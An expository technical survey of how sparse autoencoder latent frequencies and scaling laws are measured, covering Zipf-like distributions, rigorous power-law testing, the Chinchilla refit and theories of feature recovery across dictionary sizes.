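Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law. If a dictionary with F live latents contains the F most common concepts, and the concept at rank r has frequency C/r, then the rarest concept in the dictionary has frequency C/F. A dictionary ten times larger would include concepts ten times rarer, or a hundred times rarer if frequencies fell as 1/r² instead. The curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided when Templeton and colleagues rescaled them by the number of live latents, which favours an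 exponent near 1 without relying on counts of how often latents fire.

The result rests on only three dictionaries, the largest of which has 12 times as many live features as the smallest. Another possible explanation is that a concept has to appear some minimum number of times in the training text for an autoencoder to learn it, in which case the threshold would depend on the amount of text. The concept frequencies come from searching for each name as a separate word, so the count for the element lead includes the verb. And because the autoencoders and Claude trained on very similar text, the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the autoencoders' training text from the effect of its frequency in Claude's.

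A model can have a concept even if no single latent represents it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The experiment therefore measures which concepts get their own latent, and the full set of the model's features could be distributed differently.

### Why latent frequencies are not feature frequencies

Larger dictionaries often split one latent into several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Suppose a "mentions a month" latent fires on 1.2 percent of tokens, and a larger dictionary replaces it with one latent per month. One point near the top of the curve becomes twelve points further down, at about 0.1 percent each, although the language model has not changed.

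Linguists have a milder version of this problem, since they can count "run" and "runs" as two words or as one. Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015), in *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, counted both ways and found a power law over several orders of magnitude each time, but could not show that its tail stays exactly the same. The problem is harder for features because nobody knows which unit is the right one to count.

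Dictionaries also give common features more than their share of latents. Song and colleagues simulated ten groups of 80 features each, with group frequencies following Zipf's law, and trained an autoencoder with only 80 latents. The number of latents for each group was roughly proportional to the group's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 38 of the 80 latents and the rarest gets one or two, compared with 27 and three if latents were allocated in proportion to frequency.

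The rare end of the curve depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90 percent of latents are dead in very large dictionaries without countermeasures, and that an improved recipe reduced this to 7 percent for 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same recipe left almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on the protein model AlphaFold3. Enlarging the dictionary doesn't necessarily help. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), tripling it raised the share of dead latents on Qwen3-8B from 77.4 to 89.4 percent, while a different rule for scoring latents gave 28.2 percent at the original size. Among latents that do fire, the rarest in Song and colleagues' table had an average similarity of only 0.514 to their closest matches in another run, so their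 frequencies partly depend on the run.

Some training methods push latents towards the expected curve. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is in the rarest quarter and fires less than 60 percent as often as the fitted Zipf curve predicts, and adds a loss term that makes these latents more useful. If the resulting latents follow Zipf's law more closely, the closer fit is not independent evidence for the law.

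The high-frequency end of the distribution also depends on the autoencoder's design. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Sun and colleagues found latents that fire on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and come in pairs with opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the autoencoder allowed negative weights, presumably because one latent could then represent both directions. Han and colleagues argue that with 128 active latents per image patch instead of 16, most latents would fire somewhere in nearly every image, and the distribution would lose its Zipf-like shape.

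To measure such errors, researchers need data whose features they know. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated representations from 16,384 known features whose frequencies fall as a power law with exponent 0.5, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on them. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature it resembled most. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no missed or false firings. With more active latents allowed, the autoencoders detected more of the true firings but added false ones, so a feature's measured frequency depends on that setting.

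Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three common designs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance in synthetic data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. The frequency curve could be tested more directly by generating separate datasets with uniform, lognormal and Zipf feature frequencies and checking whether the latents' frequency curves differ accordingly.

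## How to test whether data follow a power law

The evidence for published power laws in latent frequencies is mostly a straight line on a log-log plot and a high R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. Data from other distributions can easily pass this check. Statisticians have developed stricter tests, but these make their own assumptions and suit a sample of latent frequencies better than a curve of loss against network size or a spectrum of eigenvalues.

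### A lognormal that looks straight

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, the density at x is proportional to

(1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²)

On log-log axes this is a parabola. If σ is large, the parabola bends so slowly that a long stretch of it looks straight.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) uses the example of a log-normal distribution with μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, keeping only values above 15. For 1,000 such values, the table shows the expected number above each of five thresholds, which span a factor of 100, and the number predicted by the best-fitting straight line on log-log axes.

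| Threshold | Expected values above it | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,345 |
| 47 | 329 | 284 |
| 150 | 81 | 60 |
| 474 | 15 | 13 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 2.7 |

The line has an R² of 0.987, well above the 0.87 to 0.89 that Peter and Søgaard found for latent frequencies. Yet the true slope steepens from −0.97 between the first two thresholds to −1.74 between the last two. The line also predicts 1,345 values above the minimum, when there are only 1,000 values in total. In a real sample the bend would be even harder to see, because it shows most clearly at the far end, where there are only a couple of values.

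A low R² would count against a power law, but Clauset and colleagues point out that R² is rarely low, whatever the true distribution. The fitted slope can also be badly wrong. A line fitted to the histogram of 10,000 synthetic values gave an exponent of 1.39, with a stated error of 0.05, when the true exponent was 2.5.

### Exponent, cutoff and p-value

Clauset and colleagues replace the line with a procedure in three steps. They assume that the power law holds only above some cutoff x_min, where the density is

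p(x) = ((α − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−α)

The share of values above x falls as x^(−(α−1)), so a log-log plot of frequency against rank has slope −1/(α − 1), not −α. Zipf's law, with slope −1, corresponds to α = 2.

The first step is to find the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above the cutoff, the logarithm of their joint probability is

n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

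Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Its standard error is about (α − 1)/√n. On the synthetic data above, this formula gave 2.50.

The formula needs a cutoff. For each candidate, Clauset and colleagues fit the exponent and compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the share of the data beyond any point and the share that the fitted law predicts. They keep the cutoff with the smallest distance. Take the eight invented values 2, 5, 8, 10, 12, 16, 25 and 80, and compare the shares at or above each value:

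| Cutoff | Values kept | α | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.92 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.26 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.37 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.37 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 3 | 2.46 | 0.24 |

A low cutoff includes values that don't follow the power law, and a high one leaves so few values that the estimate depends mostly on chance. Here the best cutoff is 8, and the exponent is 2.26 with a standard error of 0.51. Eight values are far too few in practice. Clauset and colleagues recommend at least 50 values for estimating the exponent and found that estimating the cutoff reliably takes about 1,000 values in the tail.

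The second step tests whether the fitted law is plausible. The researcher generates a few thousand synthetic datasets, drawing values above the cutoff from the fitted law and values below it from the real data. The researcher then fits each dataset in the same way as the real data, including the choice of cutoff. The p-value is the share of synthetic datasets that are farther from their own fitted law than the real data are from theirs. If it is 0.1 or less, Clauset and colleagues reject the power law. A high p-value doesn't confirm the power law, because in their tests lognormal and exponential samples of about 100 observations usually passed too.

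### Rival distributions

The third step compares the power law with other distributions, fitted to the same values above the cutoff.

| Distribution | Density proportional to |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | (1/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) |
| Exponential | e^(−λx) |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1) e^(−λx^β) |
| Truncated power law | x^(−α) e^(−λx) |

The log-likelihood ratio compares the power law with a rival distribution. It is the sum, over all values, of the log density under the power law minus the log density under the rival. A positive total favours the power law, but the total fluctuates by about √n times the standard deviation of the individual differences, so a total smaller than that is weak evidence. For the six values kept in the example, the total for the power law against the exponential is 1.20, and the typical fluctuation is 1.25. A total at least this far from zero would arise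 by chance about a third of the time, so the test does not decide between the two.

The truncated power law needs a modified test because it includes the pure power law as the special case λ = 0, so it can never fit worse. The modified test checks whether the truncated law fits better by more than chance would explain.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. The comparison with rivals left less support:

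| Support for a power law | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate, with plausible rivals | 10 | city populations, citations, wars |
| Only with truncation | 10 | earthquakes, solar flares, web links |
| None | 3 | personal wealth |

The solar flare data had a p-value of 1.00 in the second step, yet the truncated power law fitted them much better than the pure one. The lognormal was the hardest alternative to exclude, and the tests ruled it out for only one dataset, the sizes of web downloads. Even for *Moby Dick*, the power law fitted better than the lognormal by a margin that chance could easily explain, so its "good" rating reflects some judgement as well as the test results. Clauset and colleagues accept this and suggest choosing between distributions that fit about equally well by considering which mechanism could have produced the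 data. They add that for some purposes it is enough to know that the tail is heavy.

### Are scale-free networks rare?

The most heated dispute over these methods concerned networks other than neural networks, such as links between websites or contacts between people. The degree of a node is its number of connections, and a network is scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Since 1999, many researchers had described scale-free networks as nearly universal.

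In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied the method to 928 network datasets. Only 4 percent met their strictest criteria, which include an exponent between 2 and 3 and no alternative distribution that fits better. They classed 49 percent as not scale-free even by their weakest criteria. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 48 percent of datasets and worse in 12 percent, and the comparison was inconclusive in the rest. These comparisons somewhat favoured the power law, because they used only the part of each distribution that a power law fitted best.

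Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, had already objected to an earlier version of this work that nobody should expect pure power laws in real data, any more than Newton's laws without friction on Earth. They define a power law more loosely, by requiring the share of nodes with degree above k to equal

ℓ(k) × k^(−(γ−1))

where γ is the exponent of the distribution. The function ℓ can have any shape at first, but must eventually vary so slowly that ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 for every fixed t. A logarithm qualifies. So does the degree distribution of preferential attachment, the standard model of how scale-free networks grow, although it isn't a pure power law.

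They then applied three estimators that find the right exponent for any such distribution, given enough independent data. They counted a network as a power law if all three gave an exponent below 5, and 49 percent of the undirected networks in their collection met this criterion. This doesn't directly contradict Broido and Clauset, because the collections differ and their own criteria are much looser. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, argues that the subject needn't be controversial if some of the terminology is adjusted.

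But Voitalov and colleagues conclude that a hypothesis test is impossible under the looser definition, because it concerns only the limit of infinitely large k and so no finite sample can refute it. Latent frequencies can't satisfy the definition at all. A latent can't fire on more than 100 percent of tokens, so the distribution of frequencies has no infinite tail.

Another reply, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), uses a tool from the physics of critical phenomena. It takes random subsets of a network's nodes and checks whether the degree distribution changes with subset size as it should in a scale-free network. Many networks passed, and the approach at least makes a prediction about finite data.

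### Correlated observations

The standard test assumes that the observations are independent. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, constructed a sequence whose values follow a power law exactly in the long run, although each value depends on the one before. In a run of 100,000 values, the correlation took 407 steps to die out, so the sequence contained only about 245 independent observations. The test nearly always rejected the power law because it compared the sequence's fluctuations with those of 100,000 independent values.

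Their remedy is to shuffle the data, draw a smaller sample with as many values as there are independent observations, and test that sample. On the constructed sequence, this reduced the rate of false rejections to the intended 5 percent.

They also tried it on four real datasets. The standard test rejected the law proposed for each. For earthquake magnitudes in Southern California, the rejection holds only if events more than about 100 apart are independent. The measured correlation lasted 791 events, so the law is no longer rejected. Neither is the proposed law for the gaps between occurrences of "the" in *Moby Dick*. The result for Zipf's law in *Ulysses* was uncertain, and the power law for connections in the Internet was still rejected after the correction.

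The correction makes the test fairer but weaker, because a few hundred values can't distinguish a power law from many alternative distributions. Gerlach and Altmann stress that passing the test never confirms a power law.

### Fitting curves of loss against size

Researchers who measure loss against network size choose the sizes themselves, so there is no sample of sizes to compare with a distribution. Regression is the right tool here, but it has its own pitfalls.

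The best-known case is the Chinchilla scaling law. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best division of computing power between model size and training text. In one of their three analyses, they fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure. They dropped five outliers and repeated the fit.

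| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two formulas predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97, a difference of less than 3 percent. But limited text accounts for 0.14 of the loss in the original formula and only 0.08 in the refit, because the refit has a higher floor, E, which leaves less loss for the other terms. Nobody can measure E directly, so it has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate distorts the exponents.

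The refit also changes the practical advice, because the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter and the new ones imply about 20. The lower ratio agrees with the other two analyses by Hoffmann and colleagues and with how they trained Chinchilla.

Two mistakes explain the discrepancy. The published text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the term for limited text by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. More importantly, the original team averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the optimizer stop before it reached the best fit. The same mistake made the result look far too certain. The best model size grows as computing power raised to β/(α + β), and the reported confidence interval for this exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training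 runs. Their own 80 percent interval was about 50 times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the points again and obtained a similar width, 0.045.

The fit remains ambiguous even with a better optimizer. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the usual procedure to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When the resulting curves were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

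Part of that spread came from poor optimization, because the usual fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. To separate the two causes, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best fit. On synthetic data, two curves within 1 percent of the minimum error still differed by a factor of about 75 in the computing power they implied. Researchers who extrapolate a scaling law should therefore report the whole range of curves that fit, not just the best one.

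All these curves also assume that the exponents stay the same at every size. A broken power law instead has one exponent up to some point and another beyond it. If the break lies outside the measured range, even a perfect fit cannot reveal it.

### The 1/n spectrum of the mouse visual cortex

A break in a power law can also go unnoticed within the range of the data. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice viewing about 2,800 images. They measured the variance of the responses along perpendicular directions, ordered from largest variance to smallest, and found that the nth variance was proportional to 1/n. The pattern persisted when they removed the power law present in natural images, so the brain had not simply inherited it from the images.

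They also had a theory of why the exponent would be 1. A slower decay lets the neurons carry more information, because they use more dimensions. But if the variances fall more slowly than 1/n, the responses are no longer smooth, and two nearly identical images can produce very different activity. A code with an exponent of 1 would thus be the most efficient one that is still smooth.

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) re-analysed the recordings and found a broken power law, in which the variances fall slowly at first and then about 20 percent more steeply than 1/n. About ten directions account for 30 percent of the variation. If they are right, the code is smoother than it needs to be, and the exponent is not at the theoretical limit.

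A broken power law has more constants to adjust, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence for it. Pospisil and Pillow offer stronger evidence from a simulation. They generated data with a true power law and the same noise as the recordings, and the original method consistently underestimated the exponent. That method chooses its directions from signal and noise together, and the noise turns them away from the directions in which the signal varies most. The original fit also used only the 11th through 500th variances, and Pospisil and Pillow note that there is no clear way to choose such a range in advance.

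Their own method avoids estimating individual directions. It first estimates the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on, which is possible without bias even from few images. It then looks for the spectrum that best matches these averages. In the simulations it recovered the true exponent.

### Testing latents and weights

Latent frequencies are a sample from a distribution, so the method of Clauset and colleagues suits them, with some changes. Because no frequency can exceed 1, a truncated power law is a more sensible starting point than a pure one. The method's lower cutoff also discards the rarest latents, where the reported power laws fail. Passing the test would therefore support a power law only for the more common latents, and researchers would need to report how many remain and how wide a range of frequencies they cover.

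The synthetic datasets for the p-value have to satisfy the same constraints as the real one, such as the fixed sum of the frequencies in a TopK autoencoder. Tokens from the same document share a topic, so a latent that fires once is likely to fire again nearby. Resampling whole documents therefore gives a more accurate error estimate for each frequency than resampling tokens. The latents aren't independent either, because they compete during training to represent the same features. Training the autoencoder several times would show how much the curve varies.

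Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries have enough latents for such a test, and counting firings on more text takes little compute. But their fits rely on R², as do those of Ayonrinde and of Han and colleagues.

Researchers have gone further with weight spectra, the eigenvalues of WᵀW for a trained weight matrix W. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney fit power laws to these spectra by maximum likelihood and choose the cutoff by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The p-value is harder to adapt because the eigenvalues of many random matrices are spaced more evenly than independent draws would be. A comparison with independent draws may therefore accept a power law too readily, the opposite of the error that Gerlach and Altmann found. A sounder test would compare the observed spectrum with spectra computed in the same way from whole randomly generated matrices.

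## How sparse autoencoders change with size

Most of what researchers measure with a sparse autoencoder depends on how many latents it has. Its error falls along a smooth curve as the number of latents grows, and a simple argument from feature frequencies predicts a curve of this shape. It is harder to tell whether larger autoencoders keep the features that smaller ones found. A theory from 2026 predicts which features they keep.

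### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns a representation x, which has m entries, into a much longer list f with one weight for each of its N latents:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its weight and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training lowers the squared error |x − x̂|². With more latents than dimensions, the autoencoder could do this by copying the entries of x into the latents, so it also needs a constraint that keeps most weights at zero.

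One option is to use a ReLU for σ and add a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the weights. The penalty makes the weights too small. Suppose one latent has exactly the right direction, its weight is f, and the feature's true strength is s. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a weight of 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 gets a weight of 0.

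TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest weights, need no penalty and so avoid the shrinkage. But they use k latents for every token, however complicated its representation is. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold.

### Fitted curves

The first scaling laws for dictionaries appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), whose results are meant to be treated like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team trained autoencoders on one layer of a four-layer transformer and looked for the lowest loss at each compute budget. Compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. A month later, Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. The loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose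 the training length and learning rate of their largest dictionary. In both studies the loss included the sparsity penalty, so losses for different values of λ are not comparable.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, separated error from sparsity by using TopK. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 until the error stopped improving, and divided it by the error of always guessing the average representation. For GPT-4, the fitted formula is

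error = 0.61 × k^0.26 × N^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085)

The last term is a floor that does not depend on N. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected one, but including it made the fits much better. The formula gives these values:

| k | Exponent of N | Floor | Error with 131,072 latents | Error with 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 0.356 |
| 64 | −0.192 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
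| 128 | −0.221 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.277 |

With k = 32 and a million latents, more than half of the error is a floor that adding latents cannot reduce. Halving the rest of the error would take about 71 times as many latents.

Gao and colleagues point out that the floor cannot be a real limit, because an autoencoder with enough latents could reconstruct anything with k = 1, by having a latent for every possible direction. They suggest that representations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured ones are so hard to learn that their error looks constant. To test this, they trained autoencoders on random noise with 768 dimensions. The exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, which has the same width. At −0.04, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents, so the curve would look flat over any practical range.

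The formula has six fitted constants and holds only over a limited range. It fails when k approaches the width, where reconstruction becomes trivial. In GPT-2 small, the trends bent noticeably at k = 512. Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their largest dictionary (16 million latents) until its error levelled off, so it isn't part of the fitted series. The number of training tokens needed grew only as about N^0.65 for GPT-4. This trend has to break eventually, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

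The exponents also depend on the model and the autoencoder. Larger language models gave worse exponents, and ReLU autoencoders gave shallower curves than TopK. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents of −0.12 for embeddings of astronomy abstracts and −0.13 for computer science abstracts, both with k = 16. Gao and colleagues' formula also gives −0.13 at the same k, but the agreement means little because only their fit includes a floor.

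### From feature frequencies to a power law

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive a power law by adapting Ari Brill's model of how neural networks scale. They assume that each feature has its own subspace, perpendicular to all the others, and that each latent fires for only one feature. The loss then splits into one term per feature:

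loss = Σ p_i L_i(n_i), where Σ n_i = N

Here p_i is the frequency of feature i, n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i(n) is the loss remaining on feature i when it has n latents. Michaud and colleagues assume perpendicular subspaces as a simplification, although this is incompatible with superposition.

If every feature is simply on or off, one latent is enough to represent it, and the best dictionary contains the N most common features. Suppose that frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), with i the feature's rank. The error from the missing features is then proportional to

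Σ_{i>N} i^(−(1+α)) ≈ N^(−α) / α

With α = 0.5, for example, four times as many latents halve this error. The derivation agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that concepts enter dictionaries roughly in order of frequency. It also relates the exponent to a quantity researchers could in principle measure separately, although nobody has a reliable value for α.

The law requires α to be positive. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, α would be zero and, with M features in total, the sum would be about ln(M/N), which is not a power law. Michaud and colleagues measured latent frequencies in two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 between ranks 100 and 10,000. They take these slopes to suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the slope in their formula is −(1+α), which would make α negative. They also note that latent frequencies may differ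 from feature frequencies.

### Latents that pile up on manifolds

A feature with several dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, can use more than one latent. Michaud and colleagues call such features manifolds. When they trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, each latent fired on one arc, a pattern they call tiling. Adding latents made the arcs shorter and lowered the loss slightly, and this continued for dozens of latents.

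Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β). One more latent for feature i then lowers the total loss by about β p_i n_i^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation this gain is equal for all features, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. It follows that

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is smaller than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. The most common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents, however large the dictionary gets. The rarest feature in the dictionary is the one for which n_i is about 1, so the number of features discovered is

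D ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a sparse autoencoder with a hundred times as many latents learns only 25 times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features D grows in proportion to the number of latents N.

The loss follows a power law with exponent −β when β is smaller than α, and −α when α is smaller. We therefore can't tell from a clean scaling law whether a larger dictionary is finding new features or tiling old ones.

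In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold, made every other feature simply on or off, and set α to 0.5. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and nearly all the remaining latents went to the manifold. A calculation with β = 0.05 agrees with this split. When the manifold has 97 million latents, one more lowers its loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Using that latent for a new feature at rank 3 million would lower the loss by about the same amount, (3 million)^(−1.5).

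Michaud and colleagues say they don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this, which depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, which would be small enough for tiling to be a serious problem. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features, such as the weekday circles in language models, also vary in intensity, so this result is probably the best reason to doubt that tiling is a serious problem.

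Tiling should also produce nearly parallel latents. In the public Gemma dictionaries, no more than about 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one dictionary more closely and found that all of those neighbours were dead. The image model Inception-v1 had many more near-parallel latents, but these could be duplicates.

### The error that remains

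*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well a linear map could predict the error vector x − x̂ from x, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A map from x to a single number predicted the error's squared length better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95 in most cases.

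A missing feature would produce predictable errors. If a dictionary has no latent for Rwanda, its error on texts about Rwanda contains that feature's direction, and a linear map can predict that part of the error from the activation x. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into this linearly predictable part and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the average number of active latents held fixed, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear part seemed to fall somewhat, but they had too few dictionaries to be sure.

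If the nonlinear error stays constant, it explains part of the floor in the scaling laws, but not all of it, because the fitted floor for Gemma is higher than the nonlinear error. Some linearly predictable error would then remain even in very large dictionaries.

To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. These autoencoders left 54 percent of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59 percent in the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so they are weak evidence that the nonlinear part contains no missing features.

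A poor encoder doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents for each input, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Dictionaries for the attention and feedforward outputs that feed into the layer predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear part. This nonlinear error affects the language model's predictions, since adding it back to the reconstruction improved them about as much as its size would suggest.

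### Different seeds, splitting and absorption

Error can fall without dictionaries converging on the same features. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds can learn different latents. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which the overlap between standard autoencoders was sometimes as low as 30 percent. With TopK autoencoders on language-model representations, they found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since an average can be high even if a substantial minority of latents have no good match.

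Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse codes to argue that TopK dictionaries should agree. If no two combinations of k latents give the same vector, and both dictionaries perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of inputs, then the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. With 16 features and k = 3, this set has 940,800 inputs. In their simulation at this size, 50,000 inputs were enough to reach a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, so the theorem requires more data than necessary. A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, while real dictionaries have substantial error.

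Changing the size of the dictionary adds two kinds of instability. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one, as happened to Templeton and colleagues' San Francisco latent. In absorption, a broad latent remains but stops firing where a narrower one fires. For example, a latent for words beginning with "a" might stop firing on words beginning with "ab". Larger dictionaries also contain new features. Templeton and colleagues' two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary.

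If this instability had no exceptions, latents would be little more than a convenient way to divide a representation, and we would learn about the autoencoder rather than the model by counting them.

### The atomic theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* starts from the opposite assumption, that every model has one true list of features. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. Their postulate is the sparse-sum version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is a sum

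f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

where a₁ to a_M are fixed directions of length 1. The strengths z_i(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input. With A for the matrix of directions, the postulate also requires a constant c > 0 such that

|Av| ≥ c |v| for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries

Two lists with K nonzero entries each can differ in at most 2K places, so two different sets of strengths can never produce the same vector.

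From this they prove a uniqueness theorem about other dictionaries that satisfy the same kind of condition and reproduce every representation exactly. None of them works with fewer than K active directions per input, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K. A dictionary with the same M and K as the atoms must consist of those same atoms, possibly in a different order.

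The theorem requires every combination of K atoms to occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Real text doesn't meet this condition, since many combinations never occur and some features always occur with others. For example, a text about dogs is also about pets.

The result that connects the theory to real autoencoders is the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. Let T(N) be the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the Nth. If a dictionary of N latents has the right sparsity K and close to the lowest possible error, it contains every atom whose frequency is at least

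C × T(N)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The principle assumes that no atom always accompanies another, but a second version covers simple hierarchies such as pets and dogs. T(N) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. T(N) is the same sum that gives the error in Michaud and colleagues' derivation, so it is proportional to N^(−α) if frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)). The number of guaranteed atoms then grows only as N^(α/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, this is the cube root of N, or about 51 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, ignoring C. Under Zipf's law, the number wouldn't grow unless N approached M. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations, so a stronger theorem may well be true.

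### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the latents for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger autoencoders. When they instead compared which texts the latents fired on, the shares were 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

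Chance can't explain these matches, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. But a threshold of 0.7 is too low to show that a latent is an atom. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, such as "pet" and "dog", has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so it would count as a match for either.

The second test compared dictionaries trained on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. With PCA, at most 15 percent matched, and the median was 1 percent.

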